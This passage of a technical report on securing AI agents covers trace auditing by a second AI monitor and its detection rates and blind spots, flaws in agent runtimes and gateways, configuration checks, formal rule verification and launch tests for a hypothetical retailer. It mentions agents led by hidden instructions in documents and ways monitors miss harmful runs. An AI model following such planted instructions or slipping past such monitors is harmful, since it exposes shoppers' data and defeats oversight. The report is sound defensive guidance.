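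Zhang, Yang and Xu (2026) measured detection of harmful agent behavior in *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces*. They replayed 149 recorded runs of office agents, 81 of them harmful, and had a second AI model judge the agents' actions. To save money, they also tried simple rules for selecting which actions the model should examine, such as when an agent sends data out after reading something sensitive.

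| What the second model examined | Harmful runs detected | Safe runs flagged | Tokens (pieces of text) processed per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every action | 81.5% | 11.8% | 47,800 |
| Actions chosen by untuned rules | 37.0% | 13.2% | 34,000 |
| Actions chosen by tuned rules | 72.8% | 5.9% | 14,600 |

The tuned rules cut the cost by more than two-thirds and halved the false alarms, but the second result is uncertain. It rests on four of 68 safe runs, and the same rules flagged eight of 33 in an earlier check. The researchers left out ambiguous runs and counted a run as flagged when the second model refused to read its trace. Both choices could make detection look better than it would be in a real company.

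Real companies also have far fewer harmful runs. If ten of the retailer's 10,000 daily conversations were attacks, the tuned rules would catch about seven and raise 589 false alarms. Staff would have to read some 80 alerts to find one attack. Examining every action would catch one more attack and double the false alarms. Automatically blocking conversations that trigger alerts would annoy hundreds of honest shoppers a day, so the alerts are better for choosing which conversations a person should review.

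In two of the harmful runs that the rules missed, the log identified browser clicks only by element number, so the rules couldn't distinguish a "cancel" button from a "delete" button. The retailer's tools should log what each action does in words a reviewer would understand.

Detection can sometimes work without the prompts. *TraceAegis* (2025) describes a detector that uses only the order of tool calls and their inputs and outputs, which a gateway can collect. For the refund agent, it could flag a refund issued without first looking up the order. The retailer could then monitor the agent's behaviour without giving the monitoring team access to conversations.

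For refunds, an exact comparison of records is more reliable than any of these detectors. Every night, a program can match the payment system's refunds with the gateway's tool calls and the website's sessions. If the payment system recorded 412 refunds from the agent's tool but the gateway recorded only 409 calls to it, either three refunds bypassed the gateway or the gateway's log is incomplete. Someone should investigate all three the next morning.

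## Which parts of the system must the customer patch?

In the summer of 2026, AWS and Google each disclosed a flaw in the software that runs an agent's tools, within a week of each other. Both flaws let someone run a tool without calling the model. A refund that reaches the payment system without a matching gateway record can be a sign of such a flaw. AWS fixed its flaw for every customer at once, but companies that used Google's software had to install a new version themselves.

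### One flaw that AWS fixed and one that customers had to fix

The AWS flaw was in AgentCore's managed harness, which became generally available on 17 June, according to AWS's *AgentCore harness in now generally available* (2026). The flaw affected the service until 31 July, as AWS's *CVE-2026-18830* (2026) explains, and AWS fixed it with a check on its own servers. (A CVE number identifies a publicly known flaw.)

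Google's flaw was in its Agent Development Kit (ADK), an open-source framework that companies build into their agents. Google rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, according to NIST's *CVE-2026-18236 Detail* (2026). OSV's *CVE-2026-18236* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source flaws, gives version 2.5.0 as the fix. Google couldn't install that version for its customers, because each customer's agents contain their own copy of ADK.

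| | AgentCore harness | Google's ADK |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 4 August 2026 | 29 July 2026 |
| The fix | A check on AWS's servers | Version 2.5.0 |
| Who installs it | AWS | Each customer, in every agent that uses ADK |
| Work left for the customer | Look for earlier misuse | Find the agents, upgrade, test and redeploy them, then look for earlier misuse |

A central fix is much easier for the customer, but it doesn't undo what happened before it. If the retailer's refund agent ran on the harness, someone should search the logs from before 31 July for tool calls with no matching model request.

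The damage on AWS was limited to the tools the customer had configured on the harness. A support agent with only an order lookup tool could not have sent a refund. With ADK, the retailer would have had to rely on controls outside the framework, such as a narrow role and the payment system's check for a clerk's approval.

### Who patches each layer

A software kit is a library that lets the retailer's code use the platform's services, and an agent framework is a library that runs the loop of model and tool calls. A notebook is a web page where developers run code piece by piece, and a tool server is a program that offers tools to agents, often through the Model Context Protocol (MCP) standard.

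| Layer | Who issues the fix | Who installs it | How the customer learns of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model service | Provider | Provider | Provider's bulletins and release notes |
| Agent runtime | Provider | Provider, for the parts it supplies | Bulletins and lists of end-of-support dates |
| Software kit | Provider | Customer | Bulletins and package scanners |
| Agent framework | The framework's maker | Customer | Release notes and vulnerability databases |
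| Container image | Makers of the base image and packages | Customer, by rebuilding | Image scanners |
| Notebook | Provider and package makers | Customer, for the image and packages it chooses | Bulletins and package scanners |
| Model gateway | The gateway's maker | Whoever runs it | The maker's security notices |
| Tool server | Whoever wrote it | Whoever runs it | The writer's notices, or the supplier's if a supplier runs it |

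The retailer has no software to install for a hosted model, but AWS gives little detail about patching at this layer. Its *Configuration and vulnerability analysis in Amazon Bedrock* states only that AWS and the customer share responsibility for "configuration and IT controls".

On AgentCore Runtime, who patches what depends on how the retailer deploys an agent. If the retailer uploads only its code, AWS supplies and patches the programming language and the operating system's kernel. If it supplies a container image, AWS still patches the kernel, but the retailer must rebuild the image to update everything inside. In both cases, the retailer must update the libraries its code uses.

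AWS warns that its patches can break code that relied on insecure behaviour, and recommends containers to customers who can't accept that risk. Switching to containers seems a poor choice for a small retailer, because the retailer would avoid an occasional fault but have to do regular patching itself.

AWS also stops patching old language versions. Its *Supported language runtimes and deprecation policy* ends support for Python 3.10 and 3.11 on 30 June 2026 and blocks updates to agents that use them from 31 August. After support ends, an agent on Python 3.11 could keep running with known flaws. From 31 August, the retailer couldn't even fix its own code in that agent without first moving to a newer Python. The policy's next date is 30 April 2027, for version 22 of Node.js, the other supported language environment.

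Whether a customer must patch a container image can also depend on where it runs. In 2023, researchers found flaws in TorchServe, a program inside Google's prebuilt model-serving containers. Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* said customers using these containers on its platform didn't need to act, because the platform kept TorchServe's management address off the internet. Customers running them elsewhere had to close off that address and upgrade.

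### Why one upgrade may not be enough

AgentCore's Python software kit had two flaws in the function that installs packages in a code interpreter. Anyone who controlled a package's name could run commands there. On 17 June 2026, AWS's *CVE-2026-12530* (2026) advised customers to upgrade to version 1.6.1. BeyondTrust found a way around that fix, so customers who had upgraded to 1.6.1 were still vulnerable. Thirty-six days after the first advisory, AWS's *CVE-2026-16796* (2026) advised customers to upgrade again, to 1.18.1.

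BeyondTrust published its account on 28 September. Mascellino reports that an attacker could obtain cloud credentials only if the customer used a vulnerable version, text the attacker could influence reached the function, and the interpreter had an execution role. The attack did not break the isolation around the interpreter. A retailer that had created its interpreters without a role, or had allowed only a fixed list of packages, would therefore have kept its credentials safe even before the upgrade.

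ADK's users also had to upgrade repeatedly. After a flaw in April, NIST's *CVE-2026-4810 Detail* told them to redeploy their production agents and to update any copies of ADK Web, a developer tool, on their own machines. The July flaw required an upgrade to version 2.5.0. In September, Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-79696* (2026) listed another flaw in the developer tool, which had the maximum severity score of 10 and was fixed in version 2.7.0. It affected only systems with pytest, a program for testing code. Google advised keeping the developer tool off any network. The retailer could have avoided the September flaw by leaving test programs and developer tools out of its production images.

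AWS's starter toolkit, which also created the over-broad default roles, failed to check who owned a storage bucket that it used during builds, so an outsider could insert code that then ran in the customer's agent. AWS's *CVE-2026-4269* (2026) limits the problem to versions before 0.1.13 and to builds after 24 September 2025, and tells customers to upgrade. The retailer should also rebuild every agent that it built with an old version after that date, because upgrading the toolkit doesn't change existing images.

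AWS's replacement for the toolkit, the AgentCore CLI, also had a flaw in June 2026. According to AWS's *CVE-2026-11393* (2026), another user in the same account could insert code into a file that the tool generated when a developer imported an agent. Developers install this tool on their own computers, so a company that scans only its live agents won't find old copies.

### How a customer can miss a fix

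The retailer cannot rely on its provider's bulletins to report every flaw. As of 9 September 2026, six weeks after Google disclosed the July ADK flaw, Google Cloud's bulletin page for its agent platform had no entry for it. Customers had to learn of it from ADK's own notices or a vulnerability database.

Vulnerability databases also have gaps and delays. OSV's record of the July flaw identifies ADK by its source-code repository rather than by the name of the package developers install, so a scanner that looks up package names may miss it. The record's list of affected versions also ends at 1.32.0, although the fix came in 2.5.0. The Python community's database entry for the first flaw in AgentCore's software kit, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2395*, is dated 13 July, 26 days after AWS's bulletin.

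Google's labels can also be misleading. It applied the term "exclusively hosted service" to the April ADK flaw and to a flaw in its platform's Python SDK. The term normally means that only the provider can fix a flaw, but customers had to install the fixes for these two themselves. A company that automatically ignores records with this label would have missed both fixes.

The flaw in the software kit could let an attacker run code in a developer's notebook. Google released the fix on 16 December 2025 and published its bulletin 66 days later, on 20 February 2026. Companies that updated their notebooks every month had the fix before the bulletin came out. Regular updates therefore protect against some flaws before they are announced.

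### The attacks on LiteLLM gateways

Attackers can break into a LiteLLM gateway without tampering with LiteLLM's releases. In August, Microsoft (2026) reported an attack on a gateway that its owner had left open to the internet. The attackers probably combined two flaws. A flaw in Starlette, a web library, could let someone get past the login, and a flaw in LiteLLM's functions for testing tool servers let a logged-in user run commands.

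The gateway kept its secrets in environment variables. The attackers collected the keys to AI models, the gateway's master key, passwords, and the address and login for its database. They used that login to copy more model keys and the virtual keys the gateway had issued to its users. They also prepared the machine to mine cryptocurrency and added a login key so they could return.

Microsoft recommends several settings. They would have helped at different points:

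| Setting | Likely effect on this attack |
|---|---|
| Keep management and test addresses off the internet | Keeps outsiders from reaching the flaws |
| Update LiteLLM and Starlette | Closes the likely way in |
| Allow outgoing connections only to listed services | Blocks the download of the attackers' programs and most ways of sending out the keys |
| Keep model keys in a vault | Leaves fewer keys in the environment, though hostile code in the gateway may still request them |
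| Put the database on a private network | Stops anyone from using the stolen login elsewhere, but not from the gateway itself |
| Give each team its own key with a spending limit | Limits the cost if someone steals a team's key |

The most important failure was that the public could reach the gateway's management pages and test functions. Only staff may need the management pages. If both had been on a private network, an outsider would have needed another way in, even if the retailer installed the update late.

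Microsoft's article promotes the company's own products for detecting such attacks and doesn't give the number of victims. But eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* also describes attacks on gateways and tool servers. It advises customers to run LiteLLM 1.84.0 or later and disable routes they don't use.

An update alone would not have removed the attackers' login key. In another case that Microsoft investigated, attackers changed the start-up files of a server running RAGFlow, which retrieves documents for AI models, so that the server sent them every model key entered later. If the owner had replaced the stolen keys before rebuilding the server, the attackers would have received the new ones too. A company in this position should cancel the old keys at once, rebuild the server from a clean image and only then enter new keys.

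### What a company needs before it can patch

When a provider announces a flaw in ADK, the retailer first has to find out which of its twelve agents contain ADK. A component inventory, or software bill of materials, lists every package in an agent and its version, including the packages that other packages depend on. In the LiteLLM attack, a company that had listed only LiteLLM would not have known that a flaw in Starlette, one of LiteLLM's dependencies, affected it.

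For each agent, the inventory should also record the build date, the tools used in the build, the base image and the model. The retailer could then run one search to find every agent affected by the starter toolkit's flaw. Code that developers have copied and changed needs its own entry, because a scanner may not recognise it. In its bulletins on the software kit, AWS asks customers to patch such copies. Microsoft recommends a similar inventory for models, listing each model's origin, scan results and approval.

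Developers pin a package by naming the exact version to install. Without pins, two builds of the same agent can contain different software, and the retailer may install a malicious release within minutes of its publication. In March 2026, ADK's developers pinned LiteLLM to 1.82.6 to exclude compromised versions, according to NewReleases' *github google/adk-python v2.0.0a2* (2026). But a company that kept this pin would later have been below 1.84.0, the minimum version eSecurity Planet recommends, so someone has to review the pins regularly. Waiting a few days before adopting a routine release also gives others time to discover a malicious one, though urgent security fixes need an exception.

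A package's contents can change even if its version number doesn't, so the pin should include a hash of the file. For its own images, the retailer can have its build system sign each approved image with a secret key and have a deployment check block any image without a valid signature. This keeps an unreviewed image from a developer's laptop out of production, but it doesn't help if the retailer signs an image that already contains a flaw.

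AWS tells customers to rebuild container images regularly from the latest secure base image, but doesn't specify how often. A weekly rebuild picks up a published fix within seven days, while a monthly one can take up to 31. The retailer could rebuild weekly and do an extra build for urgent fixes. Each rebuild has to update the pinned versions as well as the base image, or the new image will still contain the old software kit.

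A patched image may not reach users. Each update on AgentCore creates a new, immutable version, according to AWS's *AgentCore Runtime versioning and endpoints*. The default endpoint moves to the new version automatically, but an endpoint the retailer created, such as "production", stays on the old version until someone moves it. The retailer might see the patched version in its console while shoppers still use the vulnerable one. Its patching record should therefore show which version the production endpoint uses.

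Staged release uses the same feature. AWS's *AGENTOPS02-BP03 Implement agent behavior versioning and rollback capabilities* advises sending 5–10% of traffic to a new version, checking the results and then moving the rest. It also advises customers to be able to roll back within five minutes to a version they have marked as known good, and to rehearse this every quarter. After a security update, however, the last version marked good usually contains the flaw that the update fixed. The retailer should remove that mark as soon as the patched version has proved stable, or an automatic rollback could restore the flaw months later.

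### When the model changes

A new model can change an agent's behaviour even if the retailer hasn't edited the agent's code. It might follow a hidden instruction that the old model ignored, or call the refund tool in cases where the old model first replied with a question.

The provider can make such a change by updating its defaults. In November 2026, AWS changed the managed defaults of AgentCore's harness, according to its *Release notes for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*. Agents that use these defaults now receive whichever model AWS currently recommends, which is Claude Opus 5 in its commercial regions. The built-in tools can now retrieve web pages, work with files and delegate tasks to other agents. AWS warns that the defaults "can evolve" and tells customers who need fixed behaviour to choose the model, instructions and tools themselves. The retailer should require this for all twelve agents.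 Otherwise the support agent could gain a web tool that nobody at the retailer had approved.

AWS records the model, instructions and tools in each version of a harness. The retailer should still test whether a version that relies on managed defaults keeps the same model when AWS recommends a different one.

A security update can also change which model an agent uses. NewReleases' *github google/adk-python v2.2.0* lists security fixes alongside a new default model, a preview version of Gemini 3 Flash. A company that relied on the default would have had to accept both changes or delay the fixes. If it had named a model in its code, it could have installed the fixes and tested the new model later.

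Naming a model only postpones the change, because providers eventually retire old models, and calls to them then fail. The inventory should include each model's retirement date so that the retailer can test a replacement while the old model is still available.

Staged release reveals common problems with a new model but can miss rare ones. Suppose the support agent handles 10,000 conversations a day and the new model mishandles one in 1,000. If the new model gets 5% of the traffic, it handles 500 conversations on the first day, and the chance of at least one failure is about 39% (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰). After a week the chance is about 97%, although someone still has to notice the failure. For a refund agent with far fewer conversations, the same test could take months. So before any customer uses the new model, the retailer should run it through a fixed set of difficult cases, including documents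 with hidden instructions and requests from staff who aren't allowed to issue refunds.

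## How can the conditions be checked before launch and kept in force?

An agent that passed every test can become unsafe if someone later changes its network setting, so the retailer has to check the conditions before launch and keep checking them while the agent runs. It can block bad settings, search for existing ones, or test the boundary by trying to get past it. The rule that every agent must run in a private network shows why one method isn't enough.

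### Three ways to enforce the private-network rule

A preventive policy makes the cloud refuse a bad setting. On AWS, a company can apply one to all its accounts as an organisation limit. Sonrai Security explains that a single denial can block all of AgentCore and that a company can exempt particular identities. The retailer could use this method to let only its release program create or change an agent's runtime. The release program would check each agent's settings and stop if the network mode is public.

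This policy doesn't affect agents that were already public. Such policies can also have gaps. For example, a company can ban a family of models across its accounts, but according to Sonrai Security, it needs a separate rule in a different form to block calls through the bedrock-mantle endpoint. Microsoft advises customers to test a ban on unapproved models by trying to deploy both an approved model and an unapproved one. Testing only the unapproved one wouldn't show whether the policy blocks approved models too.

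A configuration check finds bad settings that already exist. AWS runs these checks in Security Hub, its service for collecting security findings. *Security Hub CSPM controls for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes a check that fails any runtime in public network mode and runs again when the settings change. AWS rates a failure as high severity, but the runtime stays public until someone changes the setting.

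The check reads only the network mode. If a developer puts the support agent in a private network that has an open route to the internet, the agent still passes, even though hostile code inside it could send shoppers' addresses anywhere.

A boundary test, such as the network script described earlier, would find the open route. Its result applies only to the addresses it tries and the time it runs.

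| Situation | Preventive policy | Configuration check | Boundary test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone tries to create a public agent | Blocks it | Reports it afterwards | Finds it at the next test |
| An agent was public before the rule existed | No effect | Reports it | Finds it |
| A private network has an open route to the internet | No effect, unless the policy also covers routes | Passes the agent | Finds the route |
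| Someone makes an agent public an hour after the test | Blocks it | Reports it | Misses it until the next test |

A configuration check can also fail to run without anyone noticing. Security Hub depends on AWS Config, a service that records the settings of each resource. Since February 2025, Security Hub has shown a warning if recording is off for a type of resource that it is supposed to check, according to AWS's *Document history for the Amazon Security Hub User Guide*. New checks can take one or two weeks to reach all supported regions. When the retailer starts using a region, it can create an empty agent in public mode and see whether a finding appears. (The release program would need a temporary exemption for this.)

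### What AWS's standard for AI covers

On 30 June 2026, AWS released a set of automated checks for AI services. AWS's *AI Security Best Practices standard in Security Hub CSPM* lists 31 checks. One is for Bedrock, seven are for AgentCore, and 23 are for SageMaker, a service for training and hosting a company's own models. Classmethod's *I Tried Automatically Detecting AI Assets with AWS Security Hub's New AI* found that the standard is off by default.

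Grouped by subject, the checks look like this:

| Subject | Bedrock and AgentCore | SageMaker | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption | 3 | 10 | An agent's memory uses a customer-managed key |
| Network placement and isolation | 3 | 10 | An agent's runtime is in a private network |
| Access | 1 | 1 | A gateway requires callers to prove who they are |
| Logging | 1 | 0 | A browser tool records its sessions |
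| Supported software | 0 | 1 | A notebook runs on a supported platform |
| Availability | 0 | 1 | A model runs on more than one machine |
| Total | 8 | 23 | |

Of the 31 checks, 26 cover encryption or networks. The retailer doesn't use SageMaker, so only eight checks apply to it. Three of those are for browsers and code interpreters, which the support agent doesn't have. That leaves five checks for the support agent, three of them on encryption.

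None of the 31 checks tests how broad an agent's role is. Suppose the support agent still has the default role that AWS has since narrowed, but the retailer encrypts the agent's data with its own keys, puts the runtime in a private network and requires a login at the gateway. The agent would pass all five checks and still have the permissions that made AgentCorruption possible.

AWS hasn't closed this gap with a new version. The standard is still at version 1.0.0, and AWS's list of Security Hub changes up to 30 September 2026 includes no later version.

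A practical reason for the gap is that a program can read from one setting whether a memory store has a customer-managed key, but it can't tell whether a role is too broad without knowing what the agent is for. For example, the refund agent needs permission to send refunds, but the support agent shouldn't have it. Still, some broad roles are easy to recognise. Hardly any agent needs to read every memory store in a region, so AWS could have written a check for roles that allow it.

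The checks for browsers and code interpreters cover only those that a customer has created, so a reviewer has to look separately for agents that use AWS's ready-made versions.

### How to find roles that are too broad

AWS does examine permissions in other parts of Security Hub. Since May 2026, the service has shown access that a role has but doesn't use. In June, AWS added an estimate of how much damage an attacker could do with a compromised resource, based on the effective permissions of the identities linked to it. In July, AWS added an inventory of AI resources that, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), links models and agents to the networks, identities and data stores they depend on.

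These tools can help the retailer decide which roles to review first, but a role can be too broad even if the agent uses all of its permissions. The support agent reads its own memory every day, so a tool that looks only at actions would count "read memory" as used, even though the role allows it on twelve stores and the agent needs only one. To check whether Security Hub detects this, the retailer can give a test agent such a role and wait to see what is reported.

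AWS also offers a sample assessment tool that customers can run themselves. AWS's *Security Checks Reference* lists 51 checks, including 13 for Bedrock and 13 for AgentCore. These include checks of Bedrock permissions and AgentCore resource policies, so they cover more aspects of access than the official standard does.

AWS Config has a ready-made pack of rules for Bedrock, including rules for agents. AWS's *Security and Governance Best Practices for Amazon Bedrock* calls this pack a baseline, but AWS expects customers to install it with a second pack for the supporting infrastructure.

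The retailer can fill the remaining gap with its own check. Its registry would list the resources each agent's task requires, and a program would compare this list with what the agent's role allows and report anything extra. In the earlier example, the support agent needed three permissions and the wildcard policy gave it 54, so the program would report the other 51. The program should run every night, since adding an agent or tool can widen what a wildcard role allows.

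If the retailer moves the support agent to a separate account, that account needs the same checks. AWS (2025) made another 176 Security Hub checks available through Control Tower, its tool for managing many accounts from one place. It did so six months before the AI standard came out, so the retailer should confirm that the AI checks it wants are also available in Control Tower.

### How Microsoft's benchmark differs

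The AI section of version 2 of Microsoft's cloud security benchmark has seven recommendations, covering approved models, content filters, safety instructions for the model, least privilege, human approval, monitoring and red teaming (simulating attacks to find weaknesses). Microsoft labels this version a preview and hasn't yet published baselines (sets of controls adapted to particular situations) for it.

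| | AWS's AI standard | Microsoft's AI recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Form | 31 automated checks | Seven recommendations with detailed advice |
| Status | Version 1.0.0, off by default | Preview |
| Agent permissions | Not checked | A list of allowed actions for each function, reviewed before launch and periodically afterwards |
| Private networks | Checked for AgentCore and SageMaker | Covered by a separate network recommendation |
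| Simulated attacks | None | Monthly or quarterly, and before deployment |

Microsoft's recommendations cover the subject that AWS's standard leaves out, but they depend more on people. Although the full benchmark comes with over 420 built-in policy definitions for Azure, Microsoft links only one of the seven AI recommendations, the one on approved models, to built-in policies. Its example for that recommendation blocks deployment of any model that isn't on a company's approved list. For least privilege, Microsoft recommends that a security team review an agent's permissions before launch, and in its example, the review happens again every quarter. Automated scans for excessive permissions can support that review.

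The two documents work well together, even for a company that uses only one cloud. The retailer could run AWS's checks on its settings and use Microsoft's recommendations as questions for a reviewer, since most of them don't depend on Azure.

It also needs checks for the account the agents run in. Security Hub includes 40 checks based on the general AWS benchmark from the Center for Internet Security (CIS), a non-profit that publishes secure settings for common software. These checks cover only some of the benchmark's requirements.

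### Proving a rule instead of testing it

Tests cover only the cases someone thought to try. An agent with 18 tools can make 18⁵, or almost 1.9 million, different sequences of five tool calls, even before counting different inputs. AWS's Greenlight service addresses this with automated reasoning, which uses mathematical logic to determine whether a statement follows from a set of rules and assumptions, without trying each case.

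Pogorelec (2026) reports in *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* that Greenlight blocks every tool and network destination that a team hasn't approved. It also flags conflicting rules and searches for ways an agent could reach resources outside its approved access. Before a team accepts a new rule, it can see which past calls the rule would have blocked. For example, a retailer could see that a new refund rule would have stopped 300 legitimate refunds last month, and correct the rule before any customer complains.

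Greenlight can also find permissions that are harmless separately but dangerous together, according to Frank Dickson, an analyst quoted in CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026). For example, a reviewer who looks at each permission alone might let a staff agent read customer files and send email to any address, without noticing that the agent could then email the files to a stranger.

A proof holds only if its assumptions do, so AWS goes too far in arguing that companies will have to test each rule only once (Wheatley, 2026, *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control*). Dickson lists several assumptions that AWS itself documents. The analysis assumes that tools report their actions accurately, so it can't account for an identity check that wrongly returns "verified". It covers only the runtime and gateway that the customer names, and doesn't check whether the agent can reach another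 gateway. It also reaches no conclusion on some questions.

For the refund agent, Greenlight might prove that no sequence of calls leads to a refund without a clerk's approval. But if the approval tool accepts a forged approval, the refund is still paid. The retailer therefore also needs a boundary test that submits a forged approval and tries to call the payment system while bypassing the gateway.

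The rules also have to be precise. Shashi Bellamkonda, another analyst quoted by CBINEWS, notes that a finance department can set a refund limit, but an instruction to use good judgement with upset customers still needs a person to interpret it. KBY Technologies suggests asking AWS how a customer could show an auditor that a rule such as "never share customer data" was followed. The retailer should have an answer before it relies on Greenlight as evidence.

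### A launch test for the retailer

The retailer can put its most important conditions into one test that every agent must pass. Each condition needs proof that another person can examine, because a developer's statement that "the role is narrow" leaves nothing to check. The time limits below are examples.

| Condition | Proof required | Who may grant an exception, and for how long |
|---|---|---|
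| The agent has its own role, with no access to other agents' resources | A comparison of the role with the registry, and a failed attempt to open another agent's memory | Head of security, 14 days; nobody for public agents or agents that move money |
| The agent runs in a private network and reaches only approved destinations | A passed configuration check and the results of the network script | Head of security, 30 days |
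| Each user sees only their own data | The same request from two test users, with different results | Nobody |
| The payment system enforces refund limits | A refused refund above the limit | Finance director, 7 days |
| The agent's code, prompts and settings contain no secrets | A scan of the image, instructions and environment variables | Head of security, 14 days |
| Staff can trace an action to a person | One test refund, traced from the order database back to the clerk | Head of security, 14 days; nobody for agents that move money |
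| The software is current | The component inventory, and the version on the production endpoint | Head of engineering, 30 days |
| Someone can stop the agent quickly | A timed rehearsal | Nobody |

Someone other than the developer should run the test, using the role and settings the agent will have in production. A test under a developer's broader role could pass because of permissions the agent won't have. It could also miss a permission that only the production role has.

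Nobody who is responsible for meeting the launch date should be able to grant an exception. A marketing director's reasons for launching a support agent before Christmas, however good, don't make the agent's role any safer. Whoever grants an exception should record what will reduce the risk in the meantime. For instance, if the price-comparison agent has to launch before its firewall is ready, the head of security could allow this for two weeks on condition that the agent has no access to customer data.

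An exception without an expiry date easily becomes permanent, because the agent works and nobody has a reason to revisit the exception. Calendar reminders are easy to ignore, but the retailer can add a date condition to an AWS policy so that a temporary permission ends automatically. For other exceptions, the release program can block new versions of the agent after the expiry date. The retailer should decide in advance whether the running agent must also stop. Stopping the price-comparison agent would do little harm, but stopping the stock-keeping agent could leave shelves empty.

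Spending needs a similar limit. KBY Technologies reports that AWS's new Bedrock Gateway can stop model calls once a user, group or role has spent a set dollar amount. Teams can raise the limit, and AWS records every change in CloudTrail. The service is in limited preview, so the retailer may need its own model gateway for now. With either gateway, the retailer can test the limit by setting it to one dollar and checking that calls stop soon after the agent has spent that much.

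### Configuration as code, and drift

Under configuration as code, a company writes its cloud settings in text files, and a program applies them to the cloud. The file for the support agent would name its role, network, model, tools and log settings. This gives the retailer a way to check an agent before it exists:

1. A developer proposes a change to the file.
2. A program checks the file against the baseline and rejects a public network or a wildcard in the role.
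3. A colleague reviews the change and approves it.
4. The release program applies the file to a test account, where the boundary test runs.
5. If the test passes, the release program applies the same file in production.

The files also record who changed each setting and who approved it. If an auditor asks why the support agent could contact the parcel company in March, the retailer can find the change, the reason and the reviewer.

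The live settings can still depart from the files, which is called configuration drift. Suppose the order lookup fails, and an engineer opens a route out of the support agent's network to find out why. Once the lookup works again, she forgets to close the route. The file still describes a private network with no way out, but the real network now has one.

AWS's check on the runtime wouldn't report this, because the network mode hasn't changed. A nightly comparison of all live settings with the files would detect it. If the comparison runs at 2 a.m. and the engineer makes her change at 3 a.m., the route stays open for 23 hours before anyone is alerted. The retailer can shorten this by comparing more often or by setting an alert on changes to routes. It can also prevent most such changes by letting only the release program alter production. Engineers would still need an emergency role, which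 should expire after an hour or so, and its use should alert a colleague.

A program can undo some drift automatically. Removing an unapproved route is fairly safe, because the approved file shows that the agent doesn't need it. Other repairs are riskier. If a custom browser or code interpreter is in the wrong network mode, customers can't simply switch the mode, and AWS tells them to delete the tool and create a new one. Doing this automatically could interrupt a report that staff are waiting for, so a person should choose the time.

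Comparing live settings with the approved files can't find a mistake in the files. If an approved file contains a wildcard, the live role will match it and the program will report no drift. An agent's task can also change while its permissions stay the same. The support agent may still have access to gift-card balances that it needed only for a Christmas campaign. Regular permission reviews can find this.

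The retailer may also have to prove that a condition held over time. Security Hub keeps archived findings for 30 days, down from 90 before June 2025. An auditor who asks in December about a failure that the retailer fixed in April would find no record of it there. AWS suggests exporting findings to a storage bucket to keep them longer, and the separate log account would be a good place for that bucket.

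### How far organisations comply

The training company KodeKloud's guide *Securing Amazon Bedrock and SageMaker Endpoints* reports two figures that Tenable, a security vendor, published in 2025. Among organisations using SageMaker, 91% had at least one notebook with root access, which gives users full control of the machine. Among those using Bedrock, 14% had at least one bucket of AI training data without a block on public access.

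The first figure may overstate the problem, because one notebook that allows root access is enough to count an organisation as failing. If a company has ten notebooks and each has a 20% chance of allowing root access, the chance that at least one does is 89% (1 − 0.8¹⁰). So 91% of organisations could fail even if most notebooks were set correctly. The real share of notebooks is probably higher than 20%, though, because SageMaker allows root access unless the customer turns it off, which is another default that reaches working systems.

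A bucket without the block becomes public only if someone also grants public access, so the second figure doesn't mean that 14% of Bedrock users had exposed their training data. The block keeps the bucket private if someone grants that access by mistake. AWS's AI standard has a check for root access on notebooks but none for storage buckets, so a company that relied on it alone would not detect a missing block.

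Tenable sells tools that find such settings, which gives it a reason to publish alarming numbers. A vendor's data also usually come from its own customers, who may be more careful than other companies, since they pay for security tools, or may have bought the tools because their settings were poor. The figures date from before AWS released its AI standard, so they can't show whether the standard has helped.

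Surveys are weaker evidence of compliance, because they depend on what people know and choose to report. Palo Alto Networks (2025) announced that 99% of organisations had experienced an attack on their AI applications and services in the past year. It surveyed more than 2,800 security executives and practitioners in ten countries, according to Business Today's *AI Adoption Leaves Cloud Security Struggling To Keep Up, Report Finds* (2026). Even in a sample that large, respondents may have counted different things as attacks. One might include a shopper's failed prompt injection, while another might count only a break-in. Palo Alto Networks also sells protection against such attacks. Even if the figure is right, it measures how often attackers try and is little evidence of how many companies have secured their settings.

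The Tenable figures concern notebooks and storage, and the survey concerns attacks, so neither gives the retailer a benchmark for its agents' roles. The retailer can measure its own compliance instead, but a percentage would be misleading. Checking twelve agents against eight launch conditions gives 96 results. If 95 pass, the retailer scores 99%, even if the one failure is a refund agent with access to every other agent's memory. A weekly report should therefore list each failed condition, the agent, the person responsible and the number of days since the failure.

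## How does a strong baseline change the response to a new vulnerability?

Suppose researchers announce on a Monday that an outsider can run code in an agent framework that several of the retailer's agents use. The retailer has to learn of the flaw, find the affected agents, limit the exposure, install a fix and check whether anyone has already exploited it. Each step goes faster if the relevant part of the baseline was in place before Monday.

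| Step | Condition that shortens it | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Learn of the flaw | A component inventory linked to vulnerability alerts | Someone has to read the news and recognise the framework's name |
| Find affected agents | The inventory and the agent registry | Staff ask each team and search twelve images |
| Contain | Narrow roles, private networks, egress rules and a rehearsed way to stop an agent | Staff write new rules under pressure or shut everything down |
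| Fix | Pinned versions, automated builds and a fixed set of tests | Staff rebuild each agent by hand and hope that it works |
| Establish whether anyone used it | Linked logs in a separate account | Nobody can tell, so the retailer must assume the worst |

A strong baseline helps most with containment, because narrow roles and network rules work before anyone knows about the flaw. In November 2025, Sysdig observed an attack in which an intruder found AWS credentials in public storage buckets and became an administrator in less than ten minutes. The intruder moved across 19 identities, and no team could have narrowed the permissions of that many in under ten minutes.

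A quick way to contain an agent is to remove one of three things that AWS lists as dangerous together: access to sensitive data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. The support agent has the first two by design, and its only outside link is the parcel-tracking service. If the retailer switches that service off for a day, shoppers can't track parcels but can still ask about returns.

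### The first 72 hours

CISA has published a timetable for the most serious cases. It starts when CISA adds a flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, a list of flaws that attackers have already used. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* gives the steps:

1. Within two hours, decide whether the flaw requires an urgent response, and set up communications that don't depend on the affected systems.
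2. Between two and 24 hours, save evidence that would vanish if someone switched the machine off, and then apply the patch.
3. Between six and 24 hours, begin containment without destroying evidence.
4. Between 24 and 48 hours, look for unauthorised access, movement to other systems and stolen data.
5. Between 48 and 72 hours, write a report with a timeline and recommendations.

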